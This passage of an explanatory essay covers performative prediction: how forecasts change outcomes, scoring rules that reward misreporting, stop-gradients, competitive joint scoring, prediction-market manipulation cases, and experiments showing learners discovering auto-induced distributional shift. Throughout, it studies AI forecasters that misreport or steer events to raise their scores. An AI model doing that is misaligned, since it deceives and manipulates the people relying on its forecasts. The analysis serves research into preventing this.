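Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways to reduce performative risk. If a bank now uses a model with settings φ and is considering one with settings θ, then

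$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\varphi))}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta))-\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\varphi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

where Risk(θ, *D*) is the average loss of model θ on data from *D*. Learning lowers the loss on the data as they are. Steering moves the data to where the loss is lower. Going from a forecast of 60% to 100% would raise the loss on existing borrowers from 0.24 to 0.40. The change in borrowers' behavior would then take off 0.20, leaving 0.20. A bank that tests new models only on its existing records would reject the optimal forecast at once.

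The same split works for small changes. Let *L*(*t*, *s*) be the expected loss of forecasting *t* for borrowers who reacted to a forecast of *s*. The derivative of the performative risk at *t* has one term for changing the forecast with the borrowers' behavior fixed, and one for changing their behavior with the forecast fixed:

$$\frac{d}{dt}L(t,t)=\underbrace{2(t-q)}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{0.5\,(1-2t)}_{\text{steering}}=(t-0.6)+(0.5-t)=-0.10$$

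| Forecast | Learning term | Steering term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.40 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| 50% | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 60% | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 80% | +0.20 | −0.30 | −0.10 |

A negative term means that raising the forecast lowers the loss. At 60% the forecast is already accurate, so the learning term is zero and the whole remaining gain of 0.10 per unit comes from steering. The steering term rewards changes that make default more predictable, which means more defaults when the forecast is above 50% and fewer when it is below.

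This is the same chain rule that separated conforming from forcing in the library. Learning changes the description to fit the world, as Anscombe's detective does, while steering changes the world to fit the description, as her shopper does. A forecaster's job is to learn, but both learning and steering can lower the performative risk.

Retraining follows only the learning term because it treats the last batch of data as fixed. A retrained model still influences borrowers, since 60% of them default at the stable forecast, compared with 30% under a forecast of 0%. But the bank does not consider this influence when choosing the model, so it changes borrowers' behavior without trying to.

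Other methods steer outcomes by design, though the learner need not have any goal beyond accuracy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe learners that deploy slightly different models and compare the resulting losses. A bank that tried forecasts of 55% and 65% would find losses of 0.245 and 0.235, and would raise its forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proposes first estimating how the data respond to the model, then choosing the settings that do best given that response.

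Steering can be useful. In strategic classification, for example, loan applicants change details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score, without becoming more likely to repay. A performatively optimal model accounts for this, and might rely less on details that applicants can easily change.

### Why stability is not enough

Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own opinions repeated and take this as confirmation. They prove that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model, by an arbitrarily large margin.

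Their proof uses a loss invented for the purpose. The model has a single setting θ between −10 and 10, the data always equal *z* = 0.75θ, and the loss is −θ*z* + θ²/2. The performative risk is therefore −0.25θ², so the best settings are the extremes, with a risk of −25, and the worst is 0. But for any given *z*, the best setting is θ = *z*, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. Starting from 10, θ falls to 7.5, 5.6 and 4.2, while the risk rises from −25 to −14.1, −7.9 and −4.4, and both approach 0. All three of Perdomo and colleagues' conditions hold, and they guarantee that retraining converges to the worst model.

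Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex when ε is below γ/(2β) and the data meet a further condition on how they respond. This threshold is half the level at which retraining stops being sure to converge. A convex risk has no local minimum worse than the global one, so a learner that follows its actual losses downhill can find the optimum. In the bank example, ε is exactly at the threshold, which is why the risk is a straight line. Above the threshold, the risk may not be convex, though in some problems it stays convex however strong the effect is. In one of their examples of this, a forecast of an election margin discourages people from voting.

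Optimality doesn't guarantee good outcomes either, because both definitions measure only loss. A forecast of 0% would give the fewest defaults, 30%, but its loss, 0.30, is the highest of any forecast. If the bank wants fewer defaults, it has to include them in the loss. A penalty of 1 for each default and none for forecast errors would make 0% the optimal forecast, even though it would be wrong for the 30% of borrowers who default.

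### How much a forecaster can change

A forecaster can steer only as far as people respond. *Performative Power* (2022) proposes a measure of this for firms such as online platforms. For each person *u* in a population *U*, let *z*(*u*) be the person's data as things are and *z*<sub>f</sub>(*u*) what they would be if the firm took action *f*. The firm's performative power is the largest average change it could cause with any action in the set *F* open to it:

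$$P=\sup_{f\in F}\ \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbb{E}\,\big[\mathrm{dist}\big(z(u),z_f(u)\big)\big]$$

If the bank now forecasts 60%, it could lower the default rate by 30 percentage points by forecasting 0%, or raise it by 20 points by forecasting 100%. Its power over the default rate is the larger of these changes, 0.30. This measures how far the bank could move the rate, whether or not it does so or would gain from doing so.

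A monopoly can have a lot of this power. Competition reduces it, and *Performative Power* shows that two firms offering perfect substitutes may have none. If borrowers can get the same loan from another bank, a bank that overstates their risk loses customers. The default rate then no longer depends on its forecast, ε is zero, and the stable and optimal forecasts coincide. Limiting a forecaster's power therefore removes the reward for steering without changing how the forecaster learns.

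### Predictions that pass every test

The convergence results above require the data to respond smoothly, but many decisions use a cutoff. A school may give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level, so a tiny change in the prediction can make a large difference to the student.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, dropped this requirement. He allows the outcome *y* to depend on a person's details *x* and the published prediction *p* in any way at all, as long as *y* stays within limits and the prediction doesn't change *x*. A predictor passes a test *c* if

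$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,c(x,p)\,(y-p)\,]\,\big|\le\varepsilon$$

where ε is now the permitted error. A test might pick out borrowers under 30 with a prediction of 60%, for example, and ask whether about 60% of them defaulted. A predictor that passes a whole collection of tests produces predictions that nobody using those tests could tell apart from the true probabilities.

Perdomo proves that a learner can always find such a predictor efficiently for many useful collections of tests. Before each prediction, one algorithm adds up its past errors, giving more weight to errors on similar people with similar predictions. It then looks for a prediction where the weighted errors cancel out. If its past predictions look too low even at 1, it predicts 1, and if they look too high even at 0, it predicts 0. After *n* rounds, the learner keeps all the prediction rules it has used and picks one at random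 for each new person. The error on the tests shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

For outcomes that either happen or don't, Perdomo proves that a predictor passing the right tests is also performatively stable, but such a predictor may be useless. He describes an event whose probability is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher forecasts. No single forecast is exactly right. If a forecaster switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50%, the event happens half the time, and the forecaster passes every test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. The average squared error is 0.25, the worst possible. Always forecasting 0% would make the event almost certain not to happen, while always forecasting 100% would make it almost certain to happen. Either would reduce the error to 0.01.

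So a learner that aims only to pass such tests doesn't steer towards predictable outcomes, even when it could gain a lot by doing so. But passing the tests is no evidence that the learner doesn't affect outcomes. In the bank's case, a forecast of 60% passes all the tests but leads to twice the default rate that a forecast of 0% would, and the bank can't discover this from its records.

The tests detect some steering. For example, a forecast of 100% fails the simplest test because only 80% of the borrowers default. But the tests cannot detect a forecaster who steers by choosing between two forecasts that would both come true, as in the bank run. In Perdomo's example, the steering forecasts of 0% and 100% are off by only one percentage point, so an auditor would need a lot of data to notice the error.

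### Learners with no regret

Finding a single stable model can be hard or impossible. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that once εβ/γ is clearly above 1, computing one is as hard as a class of fixed-point problems with no known efficient method. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this difficulty by letting the learner choose at random among several models.

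Their theorem concerns online learners, which update after every round. A learner's regret after *T* rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t;\theta_t)-\min_{\theta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t;\theta)$$

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round falls towards zero whatever data arrive. Farina and Perdomo prove that a random choice among the models such a learner has used over *T* rounds is performatively stable, up to an error of Regret<sub>T</sub>/*T*. They assume nothing about how people respond. The proof compares the loss on the examples the learner saw with the expected loss on the data each model produces. The differences average out to zero, leaving only the regret.

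Many standard methods have no regret, including common forms of gradient descent, which adjusts a model a little at a time in whichever direction lowers its loss. Retraining on all past data, rather than only the latest batch, also has no regret if the loss is strongly convex. For the bank's squared error, the bound for this kind of retraining is (ln *T* + 1)/*T*, or about 0.008 after 1,000 rounds.

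Retraining on all past data instead of only the latest batch can change the result. In the example where forecasts alternated between 0% and 100%, a learner that starts at 0% and retrains on all past data next forecasts 100%, then 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50% and so on, approaching 50%. That is also the performatively optimal forecast, so in this case the learner reaches the optimum without steering.

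The result also covers several learners that affect the same people, such as competing navigation apps. An earlier guarantee required the combined effect √(Σ(β<sub>i</sub>ε<sub>i</sub>/γ<sub>i</sub>)²) to stay below 1, and four learners with the bank's value of 0.5 would violate this condition. Farina and Perdomo don't need this limit, and they don't need people to forget earlier models. A version of the theorem therefore applies to a music service whose listeners' tastes reflect years of recommendations.

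Farina and Perdomo think this explains why common learning methods don't cause runaway feedback. The explanation is fair but limited, because stability holds for the random mixture and not for each model in it, and the mixture may still have the highest possible risk. They leave open which conditions would also make stable points optimal.

Regret compares the learner's losses with those of alternative models on the data that the learner's own models produced, and ignores the different data that the alternatives would have produced. A bank that always forecast 100% would have a loss of 0.20 per round, while a forecast of 80% would have had a loss of 0.16 on the same borrowers. The bank's regret would grow by 0.04 every round, so a no-regret learner can't settle on this steering forecast. A learner that instead compared the losses that actually followed each forecast, 0.24 at 60% and 0.20 at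 100%, would choose 100%.

Finding the best way to steer may be hard in practice. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* shows that in strategic classification, even a local optimum of the performative risk, meaning a point that no small change can improve, can be hard to compute. But a learner can steer without finding an optimum. The bank's forecaster, for example, gains from every small step above 60%.

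## Forecasters paid for accuracy

A forecaster paid for accuracy writes the description that it is rewarded for matching. The bank's forecaster could earn more by announcing 100% than by announcing the honest 60%, because the overstatement made borrowers more predictable. Researchers have looked for ways to reward accuracy without rewarding this kind of influence.

### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a forecasting machine built to be as accurate as possible. It is on the reading list of *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong. Sempere quotes the story's main arguments in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*.

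If the machine forecasts that stocks will rise, people buy and stocks rise. A forecast that they will fall would also come true, so rewarding accuracy gives the machine no reason to choose the forecast people would prefer. It does favor whatever is easiest to predict. The narrator keeps thinking of George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever, because that would be "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error".

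The story also describes the opposite temptation, which is to cause surprises. In a prediction market, people bet on events, and the price of a bet serves as the forecast. A trader earns most from an outcome that nobody else expects, so someone who can cause such an outcome has a reason to bet on it and then bring it about. Demski's example is flooding the streets with jelly beans.

### Looking for real cases

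Sempere collected real examples of both problems. Most show forecasts affecting events, or people interfering with forecasts, but it is hard to find one in which a forecaster became more accurate by steering events.

Some of the forecasts probably became less accurate because people acted on them. A 2014 projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 without further intervention was a gross overestimate, but it also helped prompt the international response that contained the disease. Before the 2016 US election, FBI director James Comey wrote to Congress that he had reopened an investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. He later acknowledged that his assumption that she would win was a factor in his decision to send the letter.

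Sempere also suggests that confident forecasts of a Clinton victory kept her supporters at home, citing the rise in the Democratic vote from 66 million in 2016 to 81 million in 2020. But Donald Trump's vote also rose, from 63 million to 74 million, and the two elections differed in many other ways.

In other cases, people manipulate forecasts for money or fun. A little-known pollster called Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan by 30% to 26%. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on Stabenow fell from 78 cents to 63 before closing at 70. Journalists could not establish that the poll was real, and someone who claimed to be the firm's founder boasted about the publicity in a chat room for bettors. The firm denied that it existed to move the market. The poll mostly changed what bettors believed, although Kid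 Rock later said he would take a "hard look" at running.

ReplicationMarkets, a contest to predict which scientific findings would hold up when repeated, awarded some early prizes by comparing participants' answers with one another, because the real results would take too long. In one round, a coordinated group supplied about a third of the answers, and so helped set the standard by which its own answers were scored. The organizers found that the group did less damage than they had feared.

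The best example of making the world more predictable is much older. Governments imposed permanent surnames partly to identify, tax and conscript people, but better predictions were only a means of getting money and soldiers. The investment firm Third Point comes closer to a forecaster that makes its own bets come true. It buys shares in troubled companies and replaces their managers, which other shareholders may welcome.

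An experiment from the 1960s gives firmer evidence that forecasts can change their subjects. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) describes how researchers told teachers that a test had identified pupils who were about to make remarkable intellectual gains. The researchers had actually picked these pupils, about 20% of the children, at random. Eight months later, their IQ scores had risen significantly more than the other children's. A later review warned against overstating the size of such effects, but the random selection means the researchers hadn't simply spotted the promising children.

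### Why honesty stops paying

A proper scoring rule pays a forecaster most for an honest report, provided the report cannot affect the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) analyzes what happens when the report can affect the event.

Let *p* be the announced probability and *q* the true one. Every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event comes from a convex curve *G*, meaning one that bends upwards. If the curve is smooth, the expected score is

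$$S(p,q)=G(p)+G'(p)\,(q-p)$$

This is the height, at *q*, of the straight line that touches the curve at *p*. A convex curve never falls below such a line, so the forecaster does best by announcing *p* = *q* and getting *G*(*q*). For the squared-error charge used for the bank, *G*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest at 50% and rises towards 0% and 100%. Honest forecasts of near-certain events therefore score better than honest forecasts of uncertain ones. This does no harm as long as the forecaster can't influence the event.

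Now suppose the forecast affects the event, so that *q* = *f*(*p*). Differentiating the expected score gives

$$\frac{d}{dp}S\big(p,f(p)\big)=\underbrace{G''(p)\,\big(f(p)-p\big)}_{\text{accuracy}}+\underbrace{G'(p)\,f'(p)}_{\text{influence}}$$

These are the learning and steering terms from the bank example, extended to any smooth proper rule. The influence term rewards moving the event to where the curve is higher. At the best-paid forecast, unless it is 0% or 100%, the two cancel out:

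$$p-f(p)=f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}$$

The left side is the misreport, which is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the curve is flat there.

Suppose each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true probability by a quarter of a point, half the effect in the earlier bank example. Under the squared-error charge, the forecaster does best as follows:

| Honest forecast (fixed point) | Best-paid forecast | True probability after that forecast | Misreport |
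|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 60% | 65% | 61.25% | 3.75 points |
| 70% | 80% | 72.5% | 7.5 points |
| 80% | 95% | 83.75% | 11.25 points |

Each row has exactly one honest forecast, and in every row but the first, the forecaster earns more by announcing something else. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule avoids this. For any such rule and any forecast between 0% and 100%, they construct a response *f* that makes it the only honest forecast, even though a different forecast pays more. They also show that if *f* is drawn at random from a smooth distribution, there is zero chance that the best-paid forecast is an honest one between 0% and 100%.

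### How large the misreport can be

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the misreport. If the event responds to the forecast at a rate of at most *L*<sub>f</sub>, the slope of *G* is never steeper than *L*<sub>G</sub>, and its curvature is always at least γ, then

$$\lVert p-f(p)\rVert\le\frac{L_f\,L_G}{\gamma}$$

If *L*<sub>f</sub> is below 1, dividing this limit by 1 − *L*<sub>f</sub> gives a limit on the distance between the best-paid forecast and the honest one.

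For a yes-or-no event and the squared-error charge, the misreport can be at most half of *L*<sub>f</sub>, or 12.5 percentage points when *L*<sub>f</sub> is a quarter. A forecaster can reach this limit. For example, if the honest forecast is 83.3%, the best-paid forecast is 100%, which makes the true probability 87.5%. In simulations, the limit was exact for values of *L*<sub>f</sub> up to one half.

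They also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using 1,000 random linear responses and discarding 52 because the computation took too long. The average distance between the best-paid forecast and the truth was 0.10, about the same as moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. A quarter of the forecasts were off by more than 0.138. Large errors are therefore possible without contrived examples, but random responses are little guide to how much influence real forecasters have.

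### Rules that reduce it

The designer can reduce the misreport by choosing a curve whose slope is always small compared with its curvature, such as an exponential. If *G*(*p*) = e<sup>*Kp*</sup>/*K*, then *G*′/*G*″ = 1/*K* everywhere, and the misreport is *f*′(*p*)/*K*. With *K* = 25, the forecaster in the 60% row would announce 61.3% when the true probability was 60.3%. The designer can make the error as small as they like by increasing *K*.

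However, the rule barely rewards accuracy at low probabilities. With *K* = 25, the penalty for a given misreport is nearly 500 million times larger when the true probability is 90% than when it is 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a human expert who would have millions of dollars at stake when the probability is near two-thirds, but only a few cents when it is near one-half. They prove that every rule with a similarly tight guarantee has this problem, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, the remedy fails because, under any proper rule, the guaranteed error cannot shrink faster than in proportion to the forecast's influence.

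A rule that makes forecasts nearly honest can still reward a forecaster for choosing which honest forecast comes true. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether there will be a run on a bank, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct once readers responded to it. Under the squared-error rule, the expected penalty is 0.09 for either 10% or 90%, and 0.24 for 60%. The exponential rule gives the highest reward for 90%, so it rewards the AI for making a run likely.

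Reversing the exponential curve would make the AI prefer 10%. That would be fine for this bank, but the designer would have to know in advance which outcome was better.

### Forecasting without using the influence

The forecaster misreports because it takes account of its effect on the event. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study a forecaster that doesn't. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat some quantity as a constant when calculating the derivatives that a learning program follows. Here that quantity is *f*(*p*), the true probability. The influence term disappears, which leaves

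$$G''(p)\,\big(f(p)-p\big)=0$$

A strictly convex curve with positive curvature satisfies this only when *f*(*p*) = *p*. The forecaster therefore stops changing its forecast only at a fixed point, also called a performatively stable forecast. In the 60% row of the table, it would announce 60%.

Treutlein and Hudson also describe this as a game between two parts of a forecaster. One part chooses the forecast that best matches the current beliefs, and the other updates the beliefs to account for the forecast's effect. Neither part changes anything once the forecast and the beliefs agree. A forecaster might learn to work like this from historical data, since its forecasts in training can't change what has already happened.

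Ordinary training on new events can have the same result because, like the bank's retraining, it treats each outcome as fixed. But a program that compared the average scores of many forecasts would recover the influence term, and an outer search that keeps whichever learning method has the lowest total loss could too.

A stop-gradient makes the forecaster honest but doesn't make it choose well among honest forecasts. In the bank-run example, a forecast slightly above 60% makes the probability of a run slightly higher than the forecast. Retraining therefore raises the forecast, and repeated retraining brings it to 90%. If the forecast starts slightly below 60%, retraining brings it down to 10%. Two banks with identical depositors could face very different risks of a run because their forecasting programs were initialized differently.

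Simon's work on elections, which Sempere quotes, contains a similar warning. There is always at least one public forecast that would come true without changing who wins, but there may be others that would come true and change the winner.

Treutlein and Hudson accept that fixed points can be harmful, but they still prefer forecasters with stop-gradients to those that maximize their score. Their reasons are that honest forecasts are more useful and that a forecaster with stop-gradients doesn't choose among fixed points to serve its own goal. They think the safest forecasters would predict only things they can't influence.

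The harm is also hard to notice because, as King and Mertens point out, a self-fulfilling forecast produces no error to correct. Their example is programs that predict where crime will occur. Police send extra patrols to the predicted area, and those patrols record more crime even if the amount of crime stays the same, so the forecast looks accurate.

### Two forecasters instead of one

Another approach is to ask what would happen under each possible response to the forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast can be right, because a forecast of 90% triggers the extra care that lowers the risk to 20%, and a forecast of 20% means no extra care and a risk of 90%. The best-paid forecast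 is exactly 70%, the closest the forecaster can get to 90% without triggering the care that would save most of these patients.

The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each course of action, choose the action with the lower predicted risk, and score only the forecast for that action. An honest forecaster would report a risk of 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The hospital would provide the care, and the forecaster's expected squared-error charge would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. But if the forecaster claimed that the risk with extra care was 95%, the hospital would withhold the care and never test that false forecast. It would score the correct forecast of 90% instead, and the expected charge would be only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

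Hudson credits Othman and Sandholm with proving in 2010 that this problem is general. With one forecaster and a decision maker who always takes the action that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that the best action is chosen. A symmetric rule doesn't treat particular actions or outcomes as better than others. A designer could avoid the problem by paying the forecaster according to how good the outcome is, but would then have to put a value on every outcome.

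Hudson's solution is to make forecasters compete:

1. The hospital asks two forecasters for the risk with and without extra care.
2. For each action, it uses the more favorable of the two forecasts, and it then chooses the action with the lower risk.
3. After seeing what happens to the patient, it scores both forecasts for the action it took.
4. Each forecaster receives its own score minus the other's.

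The payments always add up to zero. If both forecasters are honest about the risk without care, these are the expected payments:

| Claimed risk with extra care | What the hospital does | Payment to A | Payment to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both report 20% | Provides care | 0 | 0 |
| A reports 95%, B reports 20% | Provides care | −0.56 | +0.56 |
| A and B both report 95% | Withholds care | 0 | 0 |

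The third row can't last, because either forecaster could gain 0.56 by switching to the truth. The rule about using the more favorable forecast exists to make this possible, by letting one honest forecaster get the better action chosen. The rule also discourages false promises. If both forecasters claimed that the risk without care was only 10%, the hospital would withhold care. Either could then switch to the honest 90% without changing the hospital's decision, and gain 0.64 from the other.

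Hudson proves that when all the forecasters know the true probabilities, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. The decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. With more than two forecasters, each receives its own score minus the average of the others'. A uniqueness theorem shows that any symmetric scoring rule with these guarantees must have this form, apart from an added term that depends only on the other forecasters' reports. Hudson concludes that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident, so designers have to build them in.

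The method works only for influence that passes through the listed actions. If a diner asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes, a forecaster could still influence what the diner orders. Describing actions in more detail lengthens the list, but Hudson shows that the decision maker can find the best action by repeatedly comparing two halves of the list. A thousand actions would take about ten comparisons.

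### Would competitors make the world less predictable?

A forecaster paid to beat a rival might seem to gain from chaos, like the trader with the jelly beans. But the part of the squared-error charge that comes from the event's own uncertainty, *q*(1 − *q*), is the same for both forecasters, so it cancels. If A announces *a* and B announces *b*, A's expected payment is

$$(b-q)^2-(a-q)^2$$

Making the event harder or easier to predict changes both forecasters' scores by the same amount. Neither change helps A unless it leaves B's forecast further from the truth than A's.

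That exception matters when the forecasters know different things. Suppose B knows nothing and always announces 50%, and the hospital averages the two forecasts. If A is honest, the hospital provides the care and A earns (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09. If A claims a 95% risk with care, the average risk is 72.5% with care and 70% without it, so the hospital withholds care and A earns (0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.16. A gains 0.07 by lying, exactly what a lone forecaster would gain from the same lie. Hudson shows that averaging also works with two equally informed forecasters, but leaves the case of unequal information for future work.

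*Joint Scoring Rules* tested a small version of the method in a simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialized neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker favored actions with better predicted results. To encourage manipulation, Hudson let the training account for the forecast's effect on the decision. In one competitive version, the forecaster competed against an identical copy of itself, and in another against a slightly different forecast from the same network.

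The forecaster trained without competition became the most accurate about the actions taken, but its accuracy across all actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With either kind of competition, accuracy and results both kept improving. Hudson also tested forecasters that had already learned to manipulate decisions. Competition between slightly different forecasts removed the manipulation faster and more completely than training in which forecasts had no influence. Hudson reports these findings as graphs, and the differences between competition and no competition were statistically significant in the main comparison. The competitors shared a network, so the experiments barely tested the problem of unequal knowledge.

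### Bettors who can reach the event or the record

Hudson's forecasters can influence events only through their forecasts, but people who bet in prediction markets can also influence events in other ways. Treutlein and Hudson show that if each trader has only a small effect on the market's overall forecast, that forecast ends up close to a fixed point. Their model doesn't let traders change the result directly. Under the payment formula above, if A announces 40% and B announces 30%, A gains from anything that makes the event more likely. A can also gain by changing the record used to decide who was right.

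French police investigated a possible case of this in April 2026. The betting site Polymarket took bets on the day's temperature in Paris, as measured by a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport. On April 6 the recorded temperature reached 22°C, although it had averaged 18°C that afternoon, and KEYT reported that one user won $14,000. The sensor showed another unexpected rise to 22°C on April 15, and a user won $20,000. Betting volume on both days was more than double the usual level, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

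Météo-France, the national weather service, told DL News that it had filed a complaint about tampering, based on sensor data and physical findings on one of its instruments. Weather enthusiasts suggested that somebody had used a battery-powered hairdryer, but the reports in April did not establish the cause. If somebody did heat the sensor, they changed its reading without changing the weather.

In November 2025, Polymarket users were betting on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. The market used a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, as its record. According to 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, someone edited the map to show a Russian advance, the bet paid out, and the advance then disappeared from the map. The institute disavowed the edit and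 removed an employee, as Responsible Statecraft reported in *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. The reports don't show that whoever made the edit had placed a bet. The institute now marks the map as provisional while staff are editing it and as final when they finish, according to its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology*.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, found that former US congressman George Santos had repeatedly traded on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address (Akin Gump, *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union*). The commission described his attendance as an event that he "controlled", so protecting records would not have helped. In a settlement announced on July 31, 2026, Santos agreed to pay $35,000, about half of it profits and half a penalty,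 and accepted a three-year trading ban (Foley & Lardner, *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case*, 2026).

Santos could bet on his own attendance and make the bet come true by changing only his own conduct, which would count as conforming in the terms used for the library's robot. But the market was meant to reward people for knowing what would happen, so it should not have paid even for conforming.

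The betting exchange Kalshi has a broader rule that bars anyone with "any influence, directly or indirectly" on an event from betting on it. In April 2026 it published disciplinary notices against three political candidates under that rule (Lowenstein Sandler, *CFTC and Kalshi Announce Enforcement Actions Targeting Prediction Markets*). The rule can work for human bettors because other people can make the forecasts. If a forecaster's influence comes from publishing its forecasts, the same rule would bar it from earning anything on the forecasts people use. Counterfactual scoring tries to avoid this problem by rewarding only forecasts that nobody sees before the event.

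## Which learning systems discover that they can change the world

A learner may never discover that changing the world would increase its reward. It first has to try an action that causes the change. Its training then has to give that action credit for the result, which may come much later.

Suppose the library's robot earns a point for each silent minute, and locking the entrance takes one noisy minute. An ordinary minute is silent 70% of the time, so the robot loses an average of 0.7 of a point by locking up. It then gains an average of 0.2 of a point in each later minute, because the visitors who made 120 of the day's 600 minutes noisy can no longer get in. Over a whole day, the robot gains more than 100 points. But if its training counts only the reward for the current minute, it will favor leaving the entrance unlocked.

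Most reinforcement learning programs look further ahead than that, but give later rewards less weight. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight, so that a point earned *n* minutes from now counts as γ<sup>n</sup> of a point today. If the day is long, locking up pays when

$$0.2\,(\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\cdots)=\frac{0.2\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}>0.7$$

which requires γ to be above about 0.78. Even then, the robot has to try the lock at least once. A robot that has only ever pushed its trolley has no data on what the lock does.

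### Hidden and revealed incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, define terms for this. An incentive is *present* if some behavior would raise the learner's score. It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn that behavior more often than chance, and *hidden* if it wouldn't. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

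Machine learning already relies on keeping some incentives hidden from programs. A program could get a perfect score on its final test by memorizing the answers, but its designers keep the test data away from it. The incentive still exists, and the program could act on it if someone trained it on the test data by mistake.

The "auto-induced distributional shift" of the title is a change in a learner's data that its own behavior causes. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and prevents the crashes it warned of. It is a problem when a learner is supposed to predict people and gets better scores by changing them.

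Good behavior is weak evidence that an incentive is hidden from a learner, because the learner may have had too little training to find the influence. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tiny problems, easy enough that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals. They call these problems unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code.

### A forecast that calms the next number

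In the first test, the learner repeatedly forecasts two random numbers and is penalized by the squared error of each forecast. Both numbers average zero, so the intended answer is to forecast zero for both. But whenever the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step.

If both numbers have a variance of 1, honest forecasts have an average loss of 2 per step. A learner that always forecasts just over 0.5 for the second number has an average loss of 1.25 on that number and none on the first. The worse forecast therefore reduces the total loss by 0.75 per step.

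Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find this saving. At each step it adjusts the forecasts to reduce the error on the numbers that just appeared, which pulls the second forecast back towards zero. Like the bank's retraining, it follows the learning term but leaves out the steering term.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning, in which one learning process adjusts another. Many learners train in parallel. After a set number of steps, an outer program scores them all and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also makes small random changes to how fast each one learns. The learners follow the same gradient as before.

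The learners passed the test without the outer program. With the outer program and a large population, many learned to forecast more than 0.5 for the second number. A learner that happened to make this bad forecast had a lower total error on later steps, so the outer program copied it. These learners made the first number match their forecast by changing how it was produced, which the library calls forcing the world to conform.

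### Playing against yesterday's self

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. These are the rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward on the current step by 0.5 and lowers the reward on the next step by 1. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero so that the agent would ignore the next step, and they therefore expected it to defect. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test, because it is responding to a delayed effect that its designers meant it to ignore.

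A cooperating agent gives up reward now to improve the conditions it will meet later. Of the four ways of raising a match score, this is closest to forcing, but none strictly applies because the reward here contains no template.

Again the simple learners passed, while agents under population-based training often failed. Failures were more common when the outer program copied agents more often and when the population was larger (Krueger and colleagues tried 10, 100 and 1,000 agents). A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, which then does well and gets copied.

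The outer program evaluates agents over a longer period than the agents themselves consider, but this is only part of the explanation, because some agents failed even when the outer program made copies after every step. The other part is that an agent's current action is correlated with its previous one. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to earn 0. One that switches to defecting earns 0.5 once and then −0.5 on each step for as long as it keeps defecting, so the cooperators soon replace it.

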